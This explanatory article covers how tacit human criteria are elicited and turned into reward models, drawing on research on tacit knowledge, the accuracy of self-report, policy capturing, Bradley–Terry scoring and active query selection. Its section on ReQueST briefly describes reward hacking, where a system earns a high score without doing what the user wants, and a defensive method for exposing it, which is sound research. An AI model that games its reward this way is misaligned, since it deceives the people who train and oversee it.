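# Eliciting tacit human values and criteria for reward modelling

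## Unstated criteria and what a reward model needs

People often judge well by standards they cannot put into words. Eliciting these tacit criteria means using questions, tasks or choices to draw them out, so that another person or a machine can apply them. In AI, the usual purpose is to build a reward model, which scores a system's outputs during training in place of a human judge.

Suppose an editor chooses between two drafts of the same article. Her colleagues trust her choices, and she picks the same draft when she sees the pair again a month later. When her publisher asks how she decides, she writes a page of guidelines: put the main finding first, keep sentences short, explain technical terms. A new assistant applies the guidelines to twenty pairs and disagrees with her on seven. She agrees that the assistant followed every guideline on those seven, but she still prefers her own choices.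 At least one standard that shapes her choices is missing from the page. A tacit criterion is a standard like this, which a person uses but does not state when asked directly. The editor is the respondent, the person whose criteria someone wants to know.

### Tacit knowledge

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example, which also appears in his article *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), is that we can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it.

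Polanyi explained this by the direction of attention. A person attends from many clues to what they add up to. The editor attends to the draft, and she is aware of the rhythm of its paragraphs or the order of its facts only as clues. Some clues are subliminal, like the contraction of the eye muscles, and nobody can experience them in themselves. Others are marginal, like objects at the edge of the visual field, which a person could look at directly but doesn't because she is looking at something else. Focusing on a clue can also disrupt the performance. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to go on playing.

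Polanyi went further and held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", since people need unstated understanding to apply any rule. For example, to follow the editor's guideline about technical terms, the assistant must already sense which terms this magazine's readers will find technical.

The strength of Polanyi's claim depends on what "cannot tell" means. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether Polanyi meant that people cannot tell at a given moment or that they never can, and whether they cannot put the individual elements into words or just cannot do so for all of them at once. The answer matters greatly for elicitation, because if the editor merely cannot list everything in one sitting, more sittings will help.

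The sociologist Harry Collins divided the field by what stands in the way of telling. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguished three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it. The rules of a language are one case, and riding a bicycle through traffic is another.

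Collins classed relational tacit knowledge as weak, somatic as medium and collective as strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit. An editor's sense of what suits her magazine probably combines relational and collective knowledge.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) revisits a small survey that shows physicists using collective tacit knowledge to judge a paper's quality. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the orthodox design of their detectors. One respondent found it professionally done, with clear figures and mostly well explained equations, but the physicists still recognised it as fringe work and declined to follow it up. Asked why, they said that they had never heard of the journal or the author, and that the author had little record of accomplishment. Anyone could write those reasons down, but the physicists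 also reported "tacit aspects of style", a phrase that doesn't specify the criterion. Even a reason that looks measurable, such as the paper's inbred pattern of citations, leaves open how much self-citation is too much. Collins and Thorne trace the ability to recognise fringe work to years of mostly spoken exchange within a closed group of experts.

Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputes that such knowledge belongs to the group, arguing that Collins's evidence concerns social interaction and that nothing collective follows from it. If Turner is right, one editor may hold her whole standard herself, though she learnt it from others, but if Collins is right, interviews with her will miss part of it and it would be wise to collect judgements from several editors. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*,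 give Collins some support. The share of preference that their written criteria failed to predict grew with the number of people judging, though they do not claim to have shown that this remainder is tacit knowledge.

### Three reasons why a criterion goes unstated

Collins's kinds concern knowledge in general. Someone who has to plan an interview needs to know what has gone wrong when the respondent falls silent, and there are three main possibilities. (Plain concealment is a separate matter. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, lists it among the ways in which laboratory know-how fails to travel, and an editor who favours her friends' drafts may know it perfectly well.)

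Respondents may have no conscious access to the criterion they use. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock at those syllables, but could not identify them when asked. Other psychologists contested the result for years before its main critic accepted it. When respondents lack this access, asking more questions will not reveal the criterion and may produce a confident wrong answer. Polanyi remarks that a cyclist can be entirely wrong about how he keeps his balance and still ride without trouble. Later experiments on self-report tested how common such mistakes are. The elicitor (the person or program asking) therefore has to infer the criterion from the respondent's judgements, and should treat the respondent's explanation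 as a hypothesis.

Inferring criteria from judgements can mislead, because a feature shared by everything a person chooses may not be the reason they chose it. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. The inductance of one electrical lead mattered, and some scientists had made the lead short enough by copying an existing design, without knowing why it had to be short. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge, because the scientists were not responding to the length of the lead. The same doubt applies to an editor whose chosen drafts are all short. Brevity is her criterion only if changing the length of a draft, and nothing else, changes her pick.

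In other cases the respondent has access to their criteria but has never needed to put them into words. Collins describes a mismatch of salience between two experimenters, in which the skilled one does not realise what the other needs to be told and the other does not know what to ask. He adds that some things are easy to point at but hard to describe. His main example is measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about twenty years, and no Western laboratory matched them until June 1999, when a Glasgow team succeeded with a Russian colleague working alongside them. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to unstated technique. The crystals also caused trouble, since one that the Russians had left in Glasgow was worse than they had said.

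This is the most promising case for an elicitor. With two drafts side by side, the editor can point to differences, and a question such as "what does this one do that the other does not?" prompts her to name them. Asking for general principles helps her much less. The builders of expert systems, programs of the 1980s and 1990s meant to reproduce specialist judgement, interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that machines programmed this way lacked the experts' tacit knowledge, including the sense of when breaking a rule is legitimate.

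A person may also have no criterion until a case demands one. The editor has never had to decide whether an article drafted by a machine should sound like its nominal author, and she settles the question only when she chooses between two such drafts. The evidence for this is less direct. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. We would expect drift if people formed their criteria on the spot, but tiredness or carelessness could also cause it. If criteria do form this way, the elicitation procedure partly creates the criteria it records, so the order of the examples and the wording of the questions matter a good deal. It makes sense to use cases like those the reward model will score, vary their order, and repeat some of them after an interval.

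A respondent can stay silent about different criteria for all three reasons in a single session, and the silence looks much the same each time.

### Preference, criterion and value

A preference ranks one thing above another, as when an editor prefers draft A to draft B. A criterion is the way in which A is better, for instance that it gives the finding before the method. A value is the reason that criterion matters, perhaps that writers should respect readers' time.

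The distinction between preference, criterion and value matters because each supports different conclusions about new cases. A preference alone covers only the two drafts compared. If the assistant knows the criterion, it can judge drafts that the editor has never seen. If it also knows the value behind the criterion, it can recognize exceptions, such as a detective story, where giving the answer early would waste the reader's time. One level also doesn't determine the next. Two editors may both prefer A, one for its order and the other for its tone, and two who agree about order may disagree about why it matters.

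Preference data records people's choices, and Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different things. For example, an editor with an hour to the deadline may choose the draft that needs less work even if they prefer another.

### What a reward model is

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. In a board game, winning or losing determines the reward, but writing has no such built-in result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem with a missing reward function, and notes that helpfulness or the quality of a summary is hard to capture in a formula. Developers therefore estimate the reward from human data.

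Reward models mostly learn from pairwise comparisons, in which people judge which of two outputs is better. This is partly because, as Lambert points out, people can reliably make that judgement long before they could write the better output themselves.

A reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that computes a score. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The model takes the prompt and the response together as input. At the last position, it produces a list of numbers, which is its internal representation of the whole text. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the reward, r. Developers use the reward to pick the best of several responses or to train another model to produce responses that score higher.

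The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B receive equal rewards, the formula gives a probability of one half that a person prefers A. This probability approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above B's. Huo and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scored two answers to a question about mitochondria, giving A 1.23 and B −0.92. The difference of 2.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 that a person prefers A.

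Training starts with pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. For each pair, the training program computes the probability the model currently assigns to the person's choice and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. In the example, the loss is about 0.11 if the person chose A and about 2.26 if they chose B. The program then adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. Pairs in which the model assigned a low probability to the person's choice have the largest effect on the weights.

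The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. A score of 1.23 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and does not show that the answer is good. Because each response gets a single number, the model also cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert warns that human preferences can be circular in this way when the options are complex.

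### Why the score does not identify the criterion

Answer A about the mitochondria is correct and short, while Answer B is wrong and long. As Huo and colleagues observe, we can't tell from the scores whether the model rewards correctness, brevity or both.

Suppose a reward model gives an answer some points for being correct and some for being brief. Three very different weightings of correctness and brevity fit the original pair equally well, but they give different results on a new pair in which the correct answer is the longer one.

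| Points for correct | Points for brief | Chance of preferring correct and brief to wrong and long | Chance of preferring correct and long to wrong and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 2.15 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

A million more pairs like the original ones would not separate the three rows, but pairs in which the correct answer is the longer one would. Someone has to suspect that brevity matters before looking for such pairs, and when a criterion is tacit, possibly nobody suspects it, including the respondent.

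Examining a reward model's internal representations is of limited help in identifying its criteria. Huo and colleagues trained small classifiers to read six qualities, including correctness and verbosity, from these representations. On the simpler version of the test, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 79.6 percent, while a Llama 3.1 chat model used as a baseline averaged 75.2 percent. Much of the same information is therefore present in a model not trained to give rewards, so finding it in a reward model is weak evidence that the reward depends on it. The method also needs examples labelled for each quality, so it can't be used to look for a criterion that nobody has named yet.

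### From respondent to reward model

Methods for eliciting criteria differ a great deal in what they ask of the respondent, but the work generally runs through the same steps:

1. Choose the examples or questions. For the editor, this means pairs of drafts that differ in ways that might matter to her, including pairs in which the likely criteria conflict.
2. Collect the answers, which may be picks, ratings, explanations or remarks made while reading.
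3. Represent the criteria, as a written list with weights, as measured features of the drafts, or as the unlabelled numbers inside a network.
4. Fit the reward model, so that its scores reproduce her judgements as closely as the chosen representation allows.
5. Test it on new judgements, with drafts that played no part in the fitting. Some pairs should come up twice, because a model can hardly be expected to predict the editor better than she agrees with herself.

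## How accurately people report why they judge as they do

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for a reason, they offer a cause that seems plausible. This challenged social scientists' long-standing practice of asking people to explain their choices of jobs, detergents and political candidates. The same challenge applies to asking an editor why she chose a draft, which is the simplest way to learn her criteria.

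### Reasons that miss the cause

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. Even so, anyone who cited the knit or weave was mistaken, because both were the same in every pair.

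People also blamed things that had made no difference. Some students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55 percent of them later said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. The noise had no detectable effect on the ratings. A reward model built from reports like these would leave out a criterion people use and include one they don't.

To find out where the reasons come from, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and said how much each fact had affected their judgements. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered only general questions, such as how much knowing that someone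 was attractive would affect their liking for her.

On the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the real effects of the five facts (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), and the observers' predictions correlated .98. The readers' correlations were much lower for how much they liked her (−.31), her sympathy (.14) and her flexibility (.11), and the observers were about as accurate as the readers on each. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common beliefs about what makes a person seem intelligent or likeable, and that these beliefs happen to be right about intelligence.

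An elicitor can use observers to check the editor's explanation of her choices. If a stranger can predict those choices as well as her explanation does, interviewing her has added only common opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson mostly compared groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do so in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed the switch at once in 13 percent of 354 such trials. Including switches they reported only in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than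 26 percent. People were no more likely to notice when the two faces were less alike.

In most of the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons fitted only the face they had rejected, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde. Others must have come from the original choice, such as a remark about a smile when the photograph showed a solemn woman. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that the follow-up interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed something odd but were reluctant to mention it.

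Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. It means that an elicitor can't use confidence or detail to tell a true reason from an invented one. It doesn't show that people's reasons for ordinary choices are false. The choice of face had no consequences for the participants, and an editor would probably notice if someone swapped two drafts she had worked on.

Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. According to the video journal JoVE, the experts had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated .55 on average with the experts' ratings. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was .11.

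In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons first, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to suboptimal criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. It is therefore safer to record the editor's choice before asking her to explain it or to score the drafts on separate qualities.

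### Comparing stated and inferred weights

Policy capturing compares a judge's account with her judgements in numbers. The Brunswik Society (2022) has published a note from Joe Ward, who traced the name to informal discussions with Ray Christal and Bob Bottenberg at the Personnel Research Laboratory of Lackland Air Force Base. The procedure has five steps:

1. The elicitor describes a set of cases by their cues, which are features that someone can measure. For the editor, this might mean sixty drafts, each scored for how early the finding comes, how short the sentences are, and so on. The cues should vary independently, or the calculation cannot separate their effects.
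2. The judge rates every case, perhaps from 1 to 10.
3. A regression finds the weights b that bring a weighted sum of the cues x as close as possible to her ratings:

   rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + error

"As close as possible" means that the squared errors add up to the smallest total. The b values are the inferred weights. If all the cues are on a common scale, the size of each b shows how strongly the ratings depend on that cue.
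4. The judge divides 100 points among the cues according to how much she thinks each one counted. These points are her stated weights.
5. The elicitor rescales the inferred weights to add up to 100 and compares them with the stated weights.

The editor's results might look like this:

| Cue | Stated weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finding comes early | 40 | 60 |
| Short sentences | 30 | 10 |
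| Technical terms explained | 20 | 5 |
| Sources quoted by name | 10 | 25 |

Suppose draft A opens with its finding but has long sentences and unexplained terms, while draft B has short sentences and explains its terms but doesn't open with its finding. Neither quotes anyone. Under her stated weights, B scores 50 and A scores 40, but under her inferred weights, A scores 60 and B scores 15. A reward model that used her stated weights would rank B higher, though she would probably reject it.

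Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the research on this in 1971. Most of the judges studied were clinical psychologists making diagnoses or stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed the comparison found "serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights", as quoted by Nisbett and Wilson. Judges typically overstated the importance of minor cues and understated the importance of the few that determined most of their ratings.

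Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of these studies found at least some correspondence between the weights judges reported and the weights they actually used. They attributed this to training, because clinicians learn which test scores should matter and could state the weights before seeing any patients. They proposed that researchers also ask judges for their weights beforehand, or for the weights an average colleague would use. Researchers would then credit a judge with self-knowledge only if the weights she reported afterwards predicted her judgements better than those other weights did.

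Some of the gap may also come from the measurement. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-insight compares two estimates of the judge's weights, one inferred statistically from the judgements and one stated by the judge, and either can be wrong. Noise alone can produce a large gap. Suppose the editor knows her weights perfectly, but chance variation makes up half the variance of the inferred weights and a fifth of the variance of the stated ones. The expected correlation between the two is then the square root of 0.5 × 0.8, or about .63.

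The regression can also have the wrong form. For example, a weighted sum of cues doesn't describe how an editor judges if they reject any draft with a factual error, whatever its other merits. The regression also can't assign a weight to a criterion that nobody has turned into a cue. The influence of that criterion will appear as residual error or be attributed to a cue that tends to accompany it. Policy capturing can therefore correct the weights on a list of criteria, but it can't show which criterion is missing from the list.

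### Recognising one's own policy

Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested self-knowledge differently, by showing judges the inferred weights of several people, including their own, and asking them to find their own. Many could. Inaccurate stated weights are therefore weak evidence that a judge doesn't know her own policy, since she may only be bad at writing it down.

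In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising policies they had stated themselves than ones the researchers had inferred from their decisions. A doctor who fails to recognise an inferred policy may therefore just find such descriptions hard to tell apart.

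Recognising weights requires less of a respondent than stating them. The editor only has to see which description fits, whereas to state her weights she has to recall many choices, work out which criteria were involved and turn the importance of each into a number.

We can check a set of inferred weights by asking the editor to pick out her own policy. The elicitor describes it in plain words and mixes it with four policies inferred from other editors. An editor who guessed would be right one time in five, and would be right on three different sets only one time in 125. It probably helps to show which of two actual drafts each policy would choose, since few people can picture the effect of a weight of 25. Her colleagues should also try to pick out her policy. If they do as well as she does, she may be relying on her reputation rather than on private knowledge, though her reputation is still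 useful for building the reward model.

A person can recognise her criterion only in a description that someone has already written. If every description leaves it out, she will pick the closest one, and the criterion will stay hidden.

### When people report well

In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistics. They reanalysed the job applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own processes.

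The published figures are consistent with that conclusion. Each correlation compares averages for just five facts, so a value such as .14 could reflect close agreement or strong disagreement. Averaging also hides how accurate each person's report was. If good looks made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both said so, both reports would be accurate, but the average effect and the average report would be near zero.

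K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on whether the person attended to the information and still remembers it. People can report what they are attending to as they work, which is the basis of the think-aloud protocol. When asked about something they never attended to, or for a general cause, they have to infer an answer. On this account, the shoppers had no memory of a position effect to report, however soon they were asked. An elicitor following Ericsson and Simon would ask about particular drafts soon after each choice.

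Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to report accurately what influenced their judgments when the real influence is easy to notice, is a plausible cause, and there are few other plausible causes. Wilson conceded in 2002 that their claims had gone too far, according to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*.

The best recent evidence is more favourable to self-report than the early studies were. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices each between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers used the choices to infer how much weight each participant had given each attribute, allowing for short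 cuts such as deciding on a single attribute. Only 40 percent of participants weighed all the attributes in full, whereas earlier studies had assumed that everyone does.

Stated and inferred weights correlated .80 and .86 on average in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because people who had used only one attribute just had to name it. Without these people, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The scientists guessed .44 on average, and only three guessed .80 or higher.

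Morris and colleagues also included observers, and gave them a better chance of being accurate than Nisbett and Bellows had. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for more accurate answers about that person's weights. The participants' reports still explained more of the variation in the inferred weights than the observers' did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. This suggests that participants knew something about their choices that others could not work out by watching, though this knowledge might have come from memories of earlier choices or a theory about themselves rather than from introspection.

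However, the task made self-report easy. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table listed every attribute, such as kitchen quality, for every choice. The results therefore show how well people can weight criteria that someone has already named, but provide little evidence about tacit criteria. Morris and colleagues accept that influences may be harder to report when the options are not presented in a table.

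A student thesis on food choice by Farber (2026) suggests instead that people report their criteria inaccurately. Only 12.9 percent of its 471 participants gave the top rank to the attribute with the highest weight inferred from their choices. With nine attributes, random guessing would produce a match about 11 percent of the time. But each participant made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that estimating one person's weights takes about that many, so some of Farber's mismatches are probably errors in the inferred weights.

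Some people in the study by Morris and colleagues reported their weights almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. No trait the researchers measured, including people's ratings of their own self-insight, predicted who would be accurate. So we can't pick reliable respondents by asking them how well they know themselves. We need to test each person's stated weights against choices they have made.

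### Preferences that form during the questions

All these comparisons assume that the judge has a policy, which her report can describe accurately or inaccurately. Lichtenstein and Slovic collected the evidence against that assumption in *The Construction of Preference* (2006). In their view, people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever the question brings to mind.

Their best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets in which one offers a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but then name a higher selling price for the riskier one. If people answered both questions from an existing preference, their answers would agree. The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. An editor might likewise choose one draft over another but give the rejected one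 a higher mark out of ten.

Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, a lecture for economics students, describes a related finding by Dan Ariely and colleagues. The researchers asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. When the students were split into five groups by those digits, the top group offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard and the bottom group about $16. But all five groups offered more on average for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness because the general level of the prices was arbitrary but the order of the products was consistent.

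This is a point in favour of pairwise comparisons, since an arbitrary general level cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The disagreement between choosing and pricing remains, because the two methods rank the options differently.

If no preference existed before the question, we can't judge an elicitation by whether it matches one. The elicitor could instead test for stability by asking again later, with different wording or in a different order, and trusting the answers that stay the same. A reward model can't learn a criterion that changes from week to week, so some stability is necessary, but it isn't sufficient because a bias can be stable too. Shoppers who saw the stockings again might well favour the right-hand pair again. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* that too much thinking made people's preferences less consistent, so pressing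 the editor to reflect before each answer may make her answers less repeatable.

We could instead require the elicited criteria to predict later choices. This is a stricter test, because it uses drafts that the editor had not seen when she gave her criteria, and it can show that a fluent explanation is wrong. But it also rewards predicting mistakes. A model that gave extra points to whichever stockings lay on the right would have predicted the shoppers' choices well. Choices made in the editor's ordinary work are better evidence than choices made on the same form with the same wording, because a model can predict the latter well by learning how the form influences people.

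The third answer is endorsement on reflection, meaning the respondent sees the criterion and what it leads to, and stands by it. This would remove the position effect, because hardly anyone thinks stockings are better for lying on the right. But people also endorse what they are told about themselves. In the choice-blindness experiment, most defended choices they had never made. Reflection can also make a preference worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people choose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters some weeks later. This is better evidence than the jam ratings, where a student who disagreed with the experts may simply have had different tastes. The poster result suggests asking the editor for her endorsement with actual drafts in front of her, and asking again after she has lived with the results.

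The criteria that best predict a person's choices may not be ones she endorses. Suppose the inferred weights show that the editor favours drafts by long-standing contributors, and she is dismayed to learn this. A reward model that keeps this criterion will predict her choices better, but a model without it will make choices she would rather have made. The developers have to decide which they want before testing, because a test on her past choices will favour the model that keeps the criterion.

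## Learning from comparisons of examples

If we ask the editor which of two drafts is better, she doesn't have to state how much weight she gives each criterion. She makes the same kind of judgement she makes at work, so a standard she has never stated can still affect her answer. Comparisons are also easier than demonstrations. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out that people often find it difficult to guide a robot with many joints through a task, but they can pick the better of two movements it shows them.

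The drawback of comparisons is that each one provides very little information. A choice between two drafts provides at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. It doesn't show which difference between the drafts led to the choice, or how much better the person thought the chosen draft was. The elicitor therefore needs either a great many comparisons or carefully selected pairs.

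### From choices to weights

Much of the research on choosing pairs assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here φ (phi) is the list of an example's measured features, and w is the list of weights. Policy capturing fits the same kind of sum to ratings, but here the elicitor fits it to choices. If the editor prefers draft A to draft B, then w·φ(A) is greater than w·φ(B), and weights that give the opposite result become less plausible.

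For example, suppose only two features matter: how early the finding comes, counted in paragraphs, and how short the draft is, counted in hundreds of words. In the first pair, the finding comes one paragraph earlier in draft A, but draft B is 100 words shorter. The editor picks A, so w₁ is greater than w₂. In the second pair, the finding again comes one paragraph earlier in A, but B is now 300 words shorter. This time she picks B, so w₁ is less than 3w₂. These two choices show that she values moving the finding up one paragraph as much as cutting some number of words between 100 and 300. A third pair, with a difference of 200 words, would halve that range.

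People make slips, so it would be rash to rule out weights for good after one answer. The elicitor instead gives every candidate w a probability and updates it after each choice with Bayes' rule:

P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

The Bradley–Terry formula usually gives P(choice | w). The editor's choice raises the probability of weights that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others. If she picks the wrong draft by accident, her true weights become less probable, but later choices can correct this.

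### Working out which pair to show

Some pairs give the elicitor much more information than others. Suppose there are two hypotheses about the editor, "shorter is better" and "answering first is better", each with probability one half, and she follows her true criterion 90 percent of the time. The elicitor's uncertainty between the two hypotheses, measured by entropy (H = −Σ p log₂ p), is 1 bit.

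In one pair, draft A is shorter and also answers first. Under both hypotheses, she has a 90 percent chance of picking A, so her choice leaves the hypotheses equally likely. The entropy stays at 1 bit, so the elicitor gains no information.

In another pair, A is shorter but B answers first. If she picks B, the probability of "answering first is better" becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

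The remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. If she picks A, the probabilities of the two hypotheses swap and the entropy is again 0.469 bits. Either way, the elicitor gains 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information.

In most real cases, some answers would reduce the uncertainty more than others, so the elicitor averages over the possible answers according to how likely each one is. The result is the expected information gain of a question Q with answer q:

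EIG(Q) = H(w) − E_q[H(w | q, Q)]

E_q stands for the average over answers. Bıyık and colleagues also write the same quantity in another form:

EIG(Q) = H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | w, Q)]

The first term measures how unsure the elicitor is about what the respondent will answer. The second measures how unsure the respondent herself would be, averaged over the weights she might have. When the hypotheses conflict, the elicitor has no idea which draft the editor will pick, so the first term is 1 bit, while the editor's own unreliability makes the second 0.469 bits. When the hypotheses agree, both terms are 0.469 bits and the difference is zero.

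The second form also shows why some questions are useless. If the two drafts are identical, the elicitor can't predict the answer, but the editor has to guess too, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. An older method called volume removal selects the question likely to eliminate the most candidate weights, without accounting for how unsure the person is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical options gets the best possible score under this method. In their example, a robot needs to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The question splits the range in half, but the person can't see the difference. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a test in which each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early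 on, and volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart.

Questions become less valuable as the elicitor learns more. After the editor's first answer in the example, one hypothesis has a probability of 0.9. A second pair on which the hypotheses conflict then has an expected gain of only 0.211 bits, assuming her slips are independent. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the editor's effort from each question's gain and prove that the elicitor should stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Someone has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a minute of her time is worth. If the penalty is 0.3 bits per comparison, the elicitor should ask about one conflicting pair and stop.

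When there are many features, a computer approximates the averages by sampling many candidate weights. This is much harder when the reward model is a neural network, because each candidate is a complete network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) addresses this case.

### Inventing examples

Even the best available pair of examples may not reveal which hypothesis is right. If every short draft in the magazine's files also gives the answer first, no pair of them will separate the two hypotheses. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method in which a program invents its own examples.

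The program first learns from recorded behaviour how its environment works, so that it can generate realistic sequences of events. It then composes sequences to show to a user, who labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. (These are labels of single steps, but Reddy and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons could replace them.) The program trains several reward models on the labels and repeats the process. It looks for four kinds of hypothetical behaviour:

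- Behaviour on which the reward models disagree most, since a label there is likely to change their predictions.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward. If the user labels it as bad, this exposes reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the user wants.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger that the training data might otherwise lack.
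- Behaviour that differs most from anything the user has already labelled. This helps most at the start, when disagreement between the models is a poor guide.

For the editor, the second kind would be the draft that the current reward model scores highest. If the model has learned only that she likes short drafts, that draft might be a single sentence, and she would spot the problem at once.

An invented example can be informative but too strange to judge. ReQueST therefore looks for the sequence that maximizes J + λ log p, where J measures how well the sequence fits one of the four aims and p is its probability under the model of the environment. A larger λ makes the examples more realistic.

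Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, the agent trained in the corner near its goal, but the test started in the opposite corner, close to a trap. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose examples came only from acting in the training environment failed 75 percent of the time. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers designed the task so that those agents would rarely encounter the trap in training. Comparing the four kinds of examples with random ones from the same model of the environment, which could include the trap, was a better test. ReQueST learned faster than this baseline on the digits and in navigation, and performed better in the racing game.

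The most useful amount of realism varied by task, with unrealistic examples working best in the navigation task and realistic ones in the racing game. The users were simulated by a program that always gave the correct label, so these experiments don't show how well people judge invented cases.

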